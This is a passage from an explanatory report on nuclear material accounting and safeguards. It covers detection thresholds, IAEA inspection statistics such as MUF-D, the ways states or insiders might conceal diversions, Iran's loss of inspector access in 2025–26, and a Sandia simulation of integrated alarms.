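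If an estimate suggests an abrupt loss of more than five formula kilograms, the operator generally has to stop the related processing and telephone the NRC within 24 hours. A continuous process may run for another 24 hours while staff check the records for mistakes. According to the NRC's *Description of Requirements Under 10 CFR Part 74*, an operator that discovers an actual loss, theft or attempted theft must report it within one hour, even if the site is licensed for only a gram of material.

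These limits are much stricter for abrupt theft than for protracted theft from a process. To detect protracted theft, the operator has to analyse trends in the test results, but the eCFR sets no minimum chance of detection. The main fallback is the half-yearly inventory. Its sensitivity depends on the size of the plant, because the standard error of the MUF has to be below 0.1% of the "active inventory", which is the sum of opening stocks, closing stocks, additions and removals, excluding any figure that appears more than once.

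Suppose a plant has an active inventory of 500 kg of plutonium and a standard error of 0.5 kg, which is the limit. It would investigate a shortage above 1.5 kg, so it would have an 84% chance of noticing that 2 kg was missing. At a plant twice as large, the standard error could be 1 kg and the threshold 3 kg, and the chance of noticing the same loss would fall to 16%. Portal monitors would be more likely than the inventory to catch someone stealing slowly from the larger plant.

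The requirements are looser at sites with less sensitive material. For material of "moderate strategic significance", the eCFR requires the operator to be able to tell quickly whether it has lost more than one formula kilogram, or at least 10 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The stated objectives do not include detecting an abrupt loss within days.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would also change the agency's wider rules on security and employees' fitness for duty to reduce the regulatory burden. Public comment closed on 27 July, and the next date in a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) is 12 January 2027.

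DOE's own sites, including the nuclear weapons plants, follow its order instead of the NRC's rules. Each site sets performance goals for the parts of its accounting and control system, in line with a plan that a federal official must approve. This lets a weapons plant and a small laboratory use different tests, but it makes their performance harder to compare. DOE also requires sites with Category I or II material to hold a joint exercise at least once a year involving the accounting staff, the guards and the alarm systems. These exercises can expose communication failures that testing each department separately would miss.

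### After a theft

After a theft, investigators need to know what is missing and where it was last seen. NRC's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting* (1995) gives this as a reason for monitoring individual parts of a plant, since knowing where a loss occurred helps staff resolve the alarm and recover the material. The records should also show the missing material's chemical form and isotopic composition, which can help identify it if the police seize something similar.

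Confirming that the police have recovered everything is much easier if the thief took whole items, such as sealed cans. Each can has a number and a recorded weight, and staff can measure its contents again. Full recovery of powder from a process line is harder to confirm, because the accounts give only an estimate of the loss. If the estimate is 2 kg with a standard error of 150 g and the police recover 1.9 kg, the remaining 100 g may still be missing or may never have been stolen.

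West notes that accounting records can also serve as evidence in court. They can show that the material belonged to the site and who signed for it last. The defence may argue that someone else altered the records, so prosecutors also need the log of changes. At DOE sites, the log must show who made each change and when.

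## How international inspectors verify a state's accounts

Two-person rules and separate record-keepers protect a site against a dishonest employee, but not against diversion by the state, because everyone who signs the records may be following the same government's orders. The IAEA therefore checks the accounts with its own measurements, seals and cameras.

### From the operator's ledger to the IAEA

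The national authority (in the European Union, the European Commission) checks the operator's figures and forwards them to the IAEA. The model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets deadlines for three documents.

- An inventory change report lists each receipt, shipment, loss or other change, batch by batch. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened, so the IAEA should hear of a delivery on 3 March by 30 April.
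- A physical inventory listing shows every batch that staff found at the stocktaking.
- A material balance report sets the stocktaking against the books for the whole period. It is due, with the listing attached, within 30 days of the physical inventory.

For the workshop in the first example, the material balance report would show how the MUF of 0.2 kg arose, and the listing would show which containers held the 109.8 kg that staff found.

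The IAEA can compare these reports with each other before anyone visits the plant. A shipment from one country to another should appear in both countries' reports, with the same batch number and weight. A state must also send a special report if it thinks it has lost more material than the agreed limit, or that an unexpected change to a seal or barrier could have let someone remove material.

### Why the IAEA starts from the state's figures

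The IAEA cannot measure everything in every plant, but once a state has declared what each container holds, inspectors need to check only some of the containers. A single false entry is evidence against the whole list. Without a declaration, an inspector who found 1.9 kg of plutonium in a can would have nothing to compare it with.

The IAEA may adjust its effort to the quality of the national accounting system, but it cannot adopt the system's conclusions as its own. In 1985 the agency described verification as testing "diversion hypotheses". Its staff work out how a state might remove material from a particular plant and hide the removal, and what traces this would leave. Inspectors do not expect to see a diversion happen, so they look for anomalies such as a missing item, a damaged IAEA seal, documents that disagree or a building they cannot enter. The agency has to follow up each anomaly.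 If it explains them all, and its checks were thorough enough to have revealed a diversion, it can conclude that there was none.

This reasoning covers only the material that the state has declared. In 1985 the IAEA wrote that its statute did not allow it to search for secret nuclear activities, and that it could only check that no material flowed between the plants open to it and any hidden ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Without it, inspectors can show that a state's accounts are correct but have much less chance of showing that the accounts are complete.

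### What inspectors do at a plant

Inspectors first verify the facility's design by comparing the building with the drawings the state supplied. They look in particular for ways material could bypass the measurement points, such as an undeclared pipe that draws from a tank before the gauge, because even accurate readings would miss that material.

Inspectors then audit the books, checking that the ledger agrees with the reports the IAEA has received and with source documents such as weighing tickets and shipping papers. Operating records provide a further check, because an operator who claims to have produced 200 kg of powder should have used a matching amount of acid, electricity and furnace time.

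At the physical inventory, inspectors count the items, read their numbers and choose some at random to weigh and measure. They bring portable gamma and neutron instruments and send a few samples to the agency's laboratories in Austria. When they have to use the operator's equipment, they need evidence that nobody has tampered with it. In *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing*, Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981) recommend that inspectors help calibrate the instruments and monitor them with devices that the inspectors control. Their study, from two US national laboratories, used a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, as its reference.

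Before they leave, the inspectors put IAEA seals on verified containers and service the cameras covering stores and transfer routes. They don't rely on the operator's seals because a state that wanted to open a container could order the operator to reseal it. If an IAEA seal is broken or a camera has failed, the inspectors lose continuity of knowledge and may have to repeat their measurements.

### How many items to check

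Suppose a store holds 400 cans, each declared to contain 2 kg of plutonium, and the state wants to remove one significant quantity (SQ), 8 kg. It could empty four cans and refill them with something of similar weight. The first can an inspector picks has a 396 in 400 chance of being genuine. If it is, the second has a 395 in 399 chance, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that every can in the sample is genuine. This falls below 5% at the 211th can, so the inspector has to check 211 cans for a 95% chance of finding a fake. The formula for item monitoring in the previous section approximates this calculation.

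The state can also take less from more cans.

| How the state removes 8 kg | Cans affected | Cans to check for a 95% chance | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the plutonium from each can | 4 | 211 | A quick test that plutonium is present |
| Half of it | 8 | 124 | A rough measurement |
| A tenth of it | 40 | 28 | Neutron counting, with an error of about 1% |
| 1% of it | 400 | In principle, any one | Laboratory analysis, with an error of about 0.2% |

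Inspectors have to guard against three kinds of shortage: a can that is empty or nearly empty (a gross defect), a can with a noticeable part of its contents missing (a partial defect), and a very small shortage in each of many cans (a bias). To catch all three, they give many cans a quick test that takes minutes, measure some of those more carefully, and send samples from a few to a laboratory, where analysis may take weeks. The state should not know in advance which cans will get which test.

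The calculation fails if the sample is not random, because an operator who can steer the inspector away from one shelf can take material from it without a sophisticated way to hide the loss.

### The difference statistic D

A bias in the operator's figures may be too small to prove from any single can. If the operator's figure for one can is 20 g above the inspector's, measurement error could explain it. But if the operator's figures average 20 g higher across 40 cans chosen from 400, the likely excess across the store is 400 × 20 g, or 8 kg.

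The difference statistic D extends this calculation to the whole material balance. For each type of material, the inspector multiplies the average gap (operator's value minus inspector's value) by the number of items. The inspector then adds the results, counting opening stock and receipts as positive and shipments and closing stock as negative, as in the balance equation. As the IAEA explains in its statistical manual (1982), comparing the two measurements item by item cancels out the true content of each can, so natural differences between cans add no error.

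A state has two basic ways to hide a removal. It can keep accurate accounts and hope that the shortage passes as measurement error, or it can falsify the data so that no shortage appears. According to Hakkila and colleagues, a state that falsifies a balance has to understate the inputs or overstate the outputs or stock. It then has to falsify the accounts of the next material balance area too, because an overstated output from one area becomes an overstated input to the next.

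Suppose a plant has 50 kg of plutonium in process at the start and end of the year, receives 800 kg and fills the 400 cans. The state diverts 8 kg, so the cans contain 792 kg, or 1,980 g each. If the labels state the true weight, the MUF is 50 + 800 − 792 − 50 = 8 kg, and D is about zero because the inspector's measurements match the labels. If the labels read 2,000 g, the MUF is zero, but D is −8 kg. If they read 1,990 g, the MUF is 4 kg and D is −4 kg.

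Subtracting D from the MUF gives 8 kg in all three cases. This result, MUF-D, estimates what the MUF would have been if the inspector had measured everything. Its standard deviation is smaller than that of D because the operator's measurement errors affect both statistics and cancel. With random sampling and independent errors,

variance of MUF-D = variance of D − variance of MUF

If sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of the MUF from measurement error alone, is 3 kg and the standard deviation of D is 5 kg, then the standard deviation of MUF-D is √(25 − 9), or 4 kg. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chances of an alarm are as follows.

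| How the state hides the 8 kg | MUF | D | MUF-D | MUF test | D test | MUF-D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels, loss left in the MUF | 8 kg | 0 | 8 kg | 85% | 5% | 64% |
| False labels | 0 | −8 kg | 8 kg | 5% | 48% | 64% |
| Half of each | 4 kg | −4 kg | 8 kg | 38% | 20% | 64% |

The MUF test is the best way to detect a shortage that the state's records show accurately, but it cannot detect one hidden by well-falsified records. The D test responds only to falsification. A state that knows the inspector uses these two tests can split the loss between a recorded shortage and falsified records, but this has no effect on the MUF-D test. The separate tests are still worth running because they help to show whether investigators should look for a physical loss or a false record.

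The accuracy of the inspector's measurements limits how well MUF-D can detect missing material. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) models fuel factories that handle 200, 400 and 600 tonnes of uranium a year. One SQ of their 3%-enriched uranium is 2,500 kg. At the smallest factory, sigma-MUF is 596 kg, so the operator's own balance would almost certainly reveal a shortage of one SQ if the accounts were honest. The operator measures pellets accurately before workers load them into rods, but an inspector who arrives later has to measure the finished product from outside, less accurately. A systematic error of 1% on nearly 200 tonnes is about 2,000 kg, which would reduce the chance of detecting a shortage of one SQ with MUF-D to roughly a third.

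Checking pellets at the loading station would be more accurate. With an error of 0.1%, the product would contribute only about 200 kg. But the inspector would then need assurance that nobody swapped the pellets or rods afterwards. Reardon and colleagues conclude that inspectors with enough staff could detect gross defects anywhere in the factory, but would probably miss partial defects and biases introduced after loading unless they also used a measure such as surveillance.

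### Where seals and cameras help most

The Barnwell study calculated how well an inspector could detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium by accounting alone. The figures below use a 5% false-alarm rate and assume that the inspector has valid data and can measure as accurately as the operator.

| Part of the plant | 8 kg lost within a 7-day balance | 8 kg lost within a 360-day balance |
|---|---|---|
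| Chopping and dissolving fuel | 64% | 9% |
| Chemical separation | 97% | 20% |
| Store with 9.9 tonnes of plutonium | 26% | 13% |
| Store with 3 tonnes | 81% | 13% |
| Store with 1 tonne | 99% | 15% |

If the inspector relies on the operator's unverified data and must also test for falsification, the chance of detecting a one-week loss in the separation area falls only from 97% to 94%. The amount of plutonium in the store affects detection much more, so Hakkila and colleagues recommend storing no more than the plant needs to operate.

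They also modelled sensors on the pipes, doors and other openings through which plutonium could leave. If 8 kg was lost within ten days, the sensors had more than a 95% chance of raising an alarm in both the area where fuel arrives and is chopped up and the largest store. If the loss was spread over 360 days, the chance remained above 95% in the fuel area but fell to 19% in the store. Surveillance can therefore make up for poor accounting when plutonium is taken quickly, but someone who takes it slowly from a large store has a good chance of evading both. The sensors would also produce about seven false alarms a year in the fuel area and four in the store. These results are less certain than those for accounting because they depend on devices that developers had not yet perfected.

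Surveillance also protects the accounting data. To reflect this, Hakkila and colleagues multiply the strength of each method by the inspector's confidence that its data are genuine. If an accounting test has a 97% chance of detecting a loss but the inspector has only 50% confidence in the data, accounting provides 48.5% assurance. They offer the formula only as a qualitative guide, since nobody knew how to measure that confidence. They also found no accepted way to evaluate cameras that guard measurement instruments.

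### How quickly inspectors should detect a diversion

The IAEA wants to detect a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon, so it sets timeliness goals based on how long that conversion would take. The goal is about one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

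Between annual inventories, inspectors meet the one-month goal by making shorter visits to check stocks and transfers, examine seals and review camera recordings. Even an inspection made on schedule may come too late. A state with plutonium metal could make weapon components from it in seven to ten days, so if it took the metal just after a monthly visit, it could have the components about three weeks before the next one.

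In the 1990s, the IAEA decided how often to inspect a plant largely by the type of plant and material, whatever the country. Under its newer "state-level approaches", the agency considers each country as a whole. Analysts identify the ways a state could obtain weapon material, including from a secret plant, and concentrate inspections on the most plausible. If the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material, it can visit some sites less often and rely more on random inspections at short notice. This saves money, but it makes verification more dependent on analysts' judgement and harder for outsiders to check.

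The IAEA still uses the timeliness goals. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes them as performance targets for how often and how intensively inspectors should work. The agency applied the one-month goal on 30 July 2025, when it wrote to Iran that verification of the country's HEU was overdue.

### Iran since June 2025

Until June 2025, Iran was enriching uranium at three plants under IAEA inspection. Inspectors were at the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June and at a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the IAEA stopped its inspections that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

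The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, which contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven SQs. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The agency calculated the other 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' past output.

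On the day the bombing started, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded plant. The agency has received no account of where the uranium went, so an inspector who found an empty vault would not know whether bombs had destroyed the contents or Iran had moved them.

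Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025 and agreed procedures for new inspections in September, but cancelled that agreement in November. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), published in February, records visits to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power station, but none to the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, which stopped inspections for a second time.

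| Period | Access |
|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | None |
| Late August 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Undamaged sites only |
| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | None |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Bushehr nuclear power station |
| Rest of June to early September 2026 | None |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Bushehr nuclear power station |

Inspections at Bushehr reveal little about the main concern, Iran's stock of enriched uranium, because the operating reactor there uses Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), states that the agency cannot give the current size, composition or whereabouts of that stock. A September statement to the IAEA's board, published in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), says that Iran had allowed no inspections during the latest reporting period.

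Satellite images have partly replaced access, though they can show only that vehicles came and went, not what they carried. In February, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels.

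The latest IAEA report, from 13 November 2026, is confidential, but journalists have seen it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In the report, the agency also repeats its request for access to the bombed sites and for an account of the HEU.

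Iran argues that normal safeguards are impossible while the United States threatens further attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that the IAEA would keep Iran's information confidential. Iran promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. The agency maintains that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot make cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

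At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). By then the agency had gone seventeen months without continuity of knowledge of the HEU, compared with a detection goal of one month.

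If inspectors return, they can count the surviving containers, weigh them and measure the enrichment, then compare the total with 440.9 kg. This would be easy if the containers were intact and all in one place. If some burst under the rubble, there may be a shortage that nobody can explain. At 60% enrichment, one SQ is about 42 kg of uranium, so if inspectors lost track of a tenth of the stock, they could not rule out a weapon.

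The agency knows even less about Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed much of the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA believes it cannot restore its continuity of knowledge of centrifuge production. Inspectors could count the machines that Iran shows them, but they have no reliable total to compare that count with. Iran could have used some of the missing machines to enrich more uranium at a secret plant, so even recovering all 440.9 kg would not prove that Iran has no more.

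## One set of accounts, two suspected adversaries

The IAEA's 2015 guide recommends that a plant use one accounting and control system to meet both its safeguards obligations and its security objectives. For security, managers are trusted and use the accounts to catch individuals who steal material. Safeguards inspectors, however, have to consider that managers may be helping the government divert material and may have falsified the accounts to hide it.

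The US government recognised this difference early. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) quotes an official statement that, within a country, there was "a strong presumption" that managers and staff would follow national policy. Any diversion would therefore probably be small and involve only one or a few people. An IAEA inspector cannot rely on this presumption, because people who divert material for their government are following national policy.

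Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, add that a thief inside a plant is usually betraying their country, while someone who hides a diversion may be loyally obeying orders. Background checks that look for disloyalty may keep out thieves but won't stop obedient officials. Johnston and Maerli also estimate that a state can call on between a million and a billion times the people and money available to a small group.

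Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs compare the two uses from the accountant's side in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*. The table draws on both comparisons.

| | Nuclear security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected adversary | An individual or small group, often with authorised access | The state, perhaps with the operator's help |
| Trusted record-keeper | The operator's management and its accounting staff | Nobody at the plant, so inspectors take their own measurements |
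| Amount of concern | Grams upwards (each state sets its own limits) | One significant quantity (SQ), such as 8 kg of plutonium |
| Detection time | Seconds to minutes for alarms, days or longer for accounts | One month to one year, depending on the material |
| Accounting area | Small, often one process | Large, sometimes a whole site |
| Who sees the data | Staff who need them, and the national authority | The operator, the national authority and the IAEA |
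| Response to an alarm | The operator stops movements, searches and calls the guards | The IAEA asks for an explanation, measures again and reports its conclusion |

Material can pass every safeguards check and still be easy to steal. In a 2015 piece for Harvard's Belfer Center, Matthew Bunn gives the example of workers who leave potential bomb material on a table when they go home. A safeguards inspector would have little reason to object, since the material is still there in the morning. Inspectors also do not check how many people may enter the vault.

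Security teams use smaller accounting areas than the IAEA because they have to find the missing material, whereas the IAEA only has to reach a conclusion about the state. Larsen and colleagues add that large areas save inspectors work, because a sample does not have to grow in proportion to the stock. This is true when inspectors are looking for a fixed percentage of bad items, but not when they are looking for a fixed amount. In the earlier example, an inspector looking for a missing 8 kg had to check 211 of 400 cans. If the cans were split into four areas of 100, getting the same assurance about each area would take 208 checks in total. Large areas probably save more work by reducing the number of transfers to verify.

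### Two removals from the same plant

Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and draws up one balance at the end. Its sigma-MUF, the expected spread from measurement error, is 5 kg. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is 8.2 kg.

In the first scenario, a technician takes 40 g a week for 50 weeks, for a total of 2 kg. The annual balance has about an 11% chance of raising an alarm, compared with about 5% if nothing were missing, and any alarm would come after the last theft.

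In the second case, the state removes 8 kg. If the operator does not falsify the records, the chance of an alarm is about 48%. If the operator changes the records to match what is left, the chance falls to 5%, the same as if nothing were missing.

| Removal | State of the books | Chance of an alarm from the annual balance |
|---|---|---|
| Technician takes 2 kg in 50 thefts | Honest | 11% |
| State takes 8 kg | Honest | 48% |
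| State takes 8 kg | Falsified to match | 5% |

The technician also has to get past colleagues and the exit monitors 50 times. At the 3% risk per trip assumed earlier, the chance of discovery over all 50 trips is 78%. Such controls matter because most known thefts of nuclear material have involved insiders, according to *Using an NMAC System Enhanced for Nuclear Security* (Williams, Pope and Brodnax, 2023).

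Smaller accounting areas would also help. Suppose the plant has ten parallel production lines, each handling 100 kg a year, and each line's balance has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The alarm threshold is set high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm across the ten lines at 5%. If the technician takes all 2 kg from one line, that line's balance has about a 92% chance of raising an alarm. But if the technician takes 200 g from each line, the chance of any alarm is at most about 15%. Restricting workers to one line therefore makes the accounts much more useful, because it prevents a thief from spreading the loss.

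None of this would stop the state, which can give orders to the workers and guards and falsify the accounts of all ten lines. Detecting the diversion depends on the IAEA's own seals, cameras and measurements. If MUF-D, which corrects the operator's balance with the inspectors' measurements, has a standard deviation of 6 kg, it has a 38% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, whether or not the accounts have been falsified, but only a 9% chance of detecting the technician's 2 kg.

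Some thefts fit neither model. A general manager and a chief accountant could steal plutonium and falsify the books without their government's knowledge. The operator's accounts would then be as useless as they are against a state. Lyman and Kuperman and colleagues call the distinction between state and non-state adversaries artificial when their interests are intertwined, as when officials help a terrorist group.

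### Secrecy and disclosure

Security depends partly on thieves not knowing where the material is, so the IAEA's guide recommends limiting detailed information about quantities and locations to people who need it. But safeguards require the state to tell foreign inspectors what it has and where, and to let them check. Johnston and Maerli note that transport is especially awkward, because states usually classify the dates and routes of shipments that inspectors may want to follow.

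States also worry about commercial secrets. In 2004, IAEA inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. Brazil and the agency agreed on terms for visits later that year, but Kuperman and colleagues see the episode as evidence that even a cooperative country may resist full access.

Iran has given a security reason for its distrust. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the head of its atomic energy organisation claimed in 2012 that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA. Iran's fear of attack became harder to dismiss in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Reuters reports that the targets included a tunnel network at Isfahan where diplomats believe Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is located. A state that withholds a plant's location to protect it from bombs looks the same to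 inspectors as one that is hiding a diversion. The bombing illustrates this problem, but it does not show that the attackers learned anything from the agency.

### Reasons to explain a loss away

A larger declared measurement error means fewer alarms, so an operator has a reason to exaggerate it. If the plant in the example claims that sigma-MUF is 8 kg when it is really 5 kg, the alarm threshold rises from 8.2 kg to 13.2 kg. The chance of detecting the state's removal of 8 kg, if it has not falsified the books, falls from 48% to 15%. The chance of detecting the technician's removal of 2 kg falls from 11% to about 1%.

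An operator can also hide a shortage by recording it as waste. The IAEA guide warns against assuming that losses to waste equal the difference between the books and the stock. Bunn reports in his Belfer Center article that more than one American facility has been caught doing this. At a site that does this, MUF will be close to zero however much someone steals.

A supervisor who hears about a loss may also prefer not to believe it. Johnston and Maerli point out that bad news reflects badly on the security managers who receive it, whereas the IAEA hires inspectors to find problems. But an inspector's discovery can cause an international dispute, so the agency needs stronger evidence before it acts.

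This also affects the alarm threshold that suits each use. A security manager might accept a false alarm every five years on average, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.2 kg at the example plant. The technician's theft would then have a 33% chance of setting off an alarm. An agency about to accuse a government might want no more than a 1% chance of being wrong, which would put the threshold at 11.6 kg. A MUF of 6 kg would therefore justify a search by the security manager, but would not be enough for the agency to accuse the government.

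The two organisations can apply different thresholds to the same figures. But an operator may hesitate to open a security inquiry if foreign inspectors will read the file and ask why the plant suspected a theft. Williams and colleagues recommend that operators investigate every irregularity until they can prove that no insider caused it maliciously. Operators will accept this more readily if inspectors treat frequent inquiries as a sign of care.

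### Equipment in the suspect's building

The owner of a building normally installs security cameras to watch for thieves, but safeguards inspectors have to install theirs in buildings that belong to the state under suspicion. Johnston and Maerli describe how the IAEA leaves instruments and calibration standards unattended inside plants between visits, protected by seals. Staff from the inspected country may have to attach the seals while an inspector watches, because the state does not want foreigners handling its containers.

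Johnston and Maerli criticise the IAEA for adopting seals that American laboratories designed for domestic use. The laboratories replied that they had modified the seals first, but Johnston and Maerli found the changes very minor. Tests reported by Bunn give their concern some support. A team led by Johnston examined more than 200 types of commercial seal and defeated all of them with tools from a hardware shop, in an average of 2.7 minutes and in ways that the usual inspections would miss. Johnston later told Bunn that seals had improved somewhat. Defeating a seal is easier for a state, which can practise on identical seals for months, than for a worker who has to do it without a colleague noticing.

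The same problem affects laboratories. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the IAEA shares an on-site laboratory with the operator instead of having its own. Lyman warns of possible tampering and lists this arrangement among several questionable compromises in a system whose design was strongly influenced by cost and convenience.

Johnston and Maerli conclude that sharing monitoring equipment to save money is dubious. This is convincing for seals and cameras, which are useful only if nobody has tampered with them, but less so for scales and laboratory instruments, because inspectors can test those with weights and samples whose true values the operator does not know.

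Separate equipment also has a drawback for security. If only the IAEA can see a camera's pictures, the camera will not help the guards stop a theft in progress.

### What both uses gain from sharing

Measuring plutonium is slow and expensive, and a plant would gain little by having one team do it for security and another for safeguards. Larsen and colleagues argue that a strong domestic system supplies most of what a state needs for its reports to the IAEA. Accounts kept only to satisfy a safeguards agreement are typically not enough for security, because they lack the small areas and close control it requires. A country building its first nuclear plants should therefore design for security and derive its safeguards reports from the same records.

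Methods have already moved between the two uses. Kikuchi traces near-real-time accounting, which closes a balance every few days or weeks, to American systems developed for domestic use from the 1970s. Specialists then adapted it for international safeguards, and several plutonium plants in Japan now use it that way. Kikuchi, who has been executive director of the centre that carries out Japan's national safeguards inspections, wants to use the method for security again, with smaller accounting areas. He also proposes that national inspectors, who already have access to almost all of Japan's nuclear material, check for theft during their safeguards inspections.

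He expects this to reveal slow thefts. Avenhaus and Jaech's 1981 result implies that more frequent balances would help little with that. The smaller areas are more promising, as the ten production lines show, as long as the thief cannot reach many of them.

Measures against one adversary can also work against the other. Suppose the technician steals a whole 2 kg can from a store of 400 and leaves a convincing copy, and the operator's staff miss it. Inspectors who test 211 of the cans to check whether the state has diverted material have a 53% chance of picking the copy. Dividing record-keeping among independent employees, which protects against theft, also makes fraud by the state harder, because more people have to take part and any of them might reveal it.

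Outside measurements also limit how far an operator can exaggerate its errors. Inspectors who have measured the same containers can calculate how much their results usually differ from the operator's. If the difference is typically 0.5%, an operator's claim of a 2% error needs an explanation.

Marvin Miller expected strict IAEA goals to strengthen domestic protection too, and the example plant suggests that they would, but only to a limited extent. To have a 95% chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg, the plant would have to cut sigma-MUF from 5 kg to about 2.4 kg, which would raise the chance of noticing the technician's 2 kg from 11% to 21%.

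To have a 95% chance of noticing that 2 kg was missing, the plant would need a sigma-MUF of about 0.6 kg, or 0.06% of the plutonium it processes. That is less than the IAEA's target error for a single gravimetric analysis, so better measurement is unlikely to be enough. The plant would still need controls on its workers, such as rules on who may enter sensitive areas. Lyman points out that these rules are outside the IAEA's formal remit, even though they are among the main protections against insiders.

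### Sandia's simulation of combined alarms

Plants usually run their accounting, process instruments and physical security as separate systems. *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2011), a Sandia National Laboratories study, simulated a reprocessing plant that connected them. It assumed a non-violent insider without tools. In the connected version, an alarm from the material balances or the process instruments put the whole plant on alert. Guards might then make more rounds, or managers might change the door codes.

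In the abrupt theft, the insider removed chopped used fuel containing 8 kg of plutonium over 24 hours. The material went in two trips through a shielded cell's door, a shipping area and a railway gate. The assumed chance of detection was 25% at the door and 10% at each of the other points, rising to 50% at all three during an alert. Process instruments gave an alarm after four hours, while the plutonium balance took 24.

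In the protracted theft, the insider took 0.1% of the flow into one tank over 1,600 hours. The route was a ceiling hatch, an emergency exit and a railway wagon, with one opportunity a day. The chance of detection at each point was 5% to 10%, and an alert again raised it to 50% at all three.

| Theft | Separate systems | Connected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | About a 50% chance of detection by the end | About 100% |
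| Protracted | 95% chance of detection after about 350 hours | 95% after about 100 hours |

The three points together give about a 19% chance of detection each day. The 350 hours is explained by repetition, since the cumulative chance reaches 95% after roughly two weeks even without the accounts. Connecting the systems therefore matters more for an abrupt theft, when the guards have only a few chances to detect it.

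Cipiti and colleagues say they chose the detection probabilities arbitrarily, so the percentages are not a forecast for any real plant. Most of the improvement follows from the assumption that an alert raises each of these probabilities to 50%. The abrupt theft is also physically implausible, because used fuel is only about 1% plutonium and stealing 8 kg would mean moving roughly 800 kg of intensely radioactive metal and oxide in two trips. The simulation is better evidence that early warnings can help guards than of how much they help.

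It also assumes faster and more accurate plutonium measurements than existing plants have. The process instruments mainly track total volumes and masses, so a thief could evade them by replacing stolen solution with an equal amount of harmless liquid. Detecting the loss would then depend on the plutonium balance or a person reviewing the data.

The study included such a person, an administrator who reviewed the plant's data once a day. When the researchers switched off the balance alarms, this daily review still triggered an alert midway through the abrupt theft and after 128 hours in the protracted one. The researchers also modeled a reviewer's tendency to overlook the same thing twice. At the strongest setting, a reviewer with a 10% chance of missing a clear anomaly on the first day has a 55% chance of missing it again on the second.

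The rule for combining alarms matters as much as connecting the systems. In the simulation, any one alarm triggered an alert. At Thorp, staff trusted a faulty gauge over a correct warning from the accounts. A combined system that required its sensors to agree before alerting would repeat that mistake. Acting on any single alarm avoids it but produces more false alerts. Three independent systems, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together have a 14% chance of a false alert.

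Connecting the systems does not by itself help against a state, because the operator receives every alarm. It may make falsification easier by putting all the evidence in one place. Inspectors would need their own protected data from some of the sensors, and the operator would still have to assign the accounts and the alarms to separate staff.

### Nuclear-armed states

In nuclear-armed states, many accounts, including those of the weapons programmes, have little or no outside verification. This largely removes the friction over disclosure, but also the chance that a foreign inspector will find a false record or question an exaggerated error.

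Domestic auditors can do some of this work, though they may get used to checking paperwork. Johnston and Maerli often heard American security staff complain that following regulations and pleasing auditors sometimes took priority over protecting the material. They thought the IAEA was less prone to this because people from many countries scrutinise its work.

Outside inspection doesn't guarantee prompt detection either. Thorp was under European safeguards, which shared the IAEA's one-month detection goal for plutonium. The inspectors had access to the operator's accounts and, apparently, to separate process data, but Lyman found no indication that they noticed the leak sooner than the operator did.

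## Soviet accounting without measurement and its replacement

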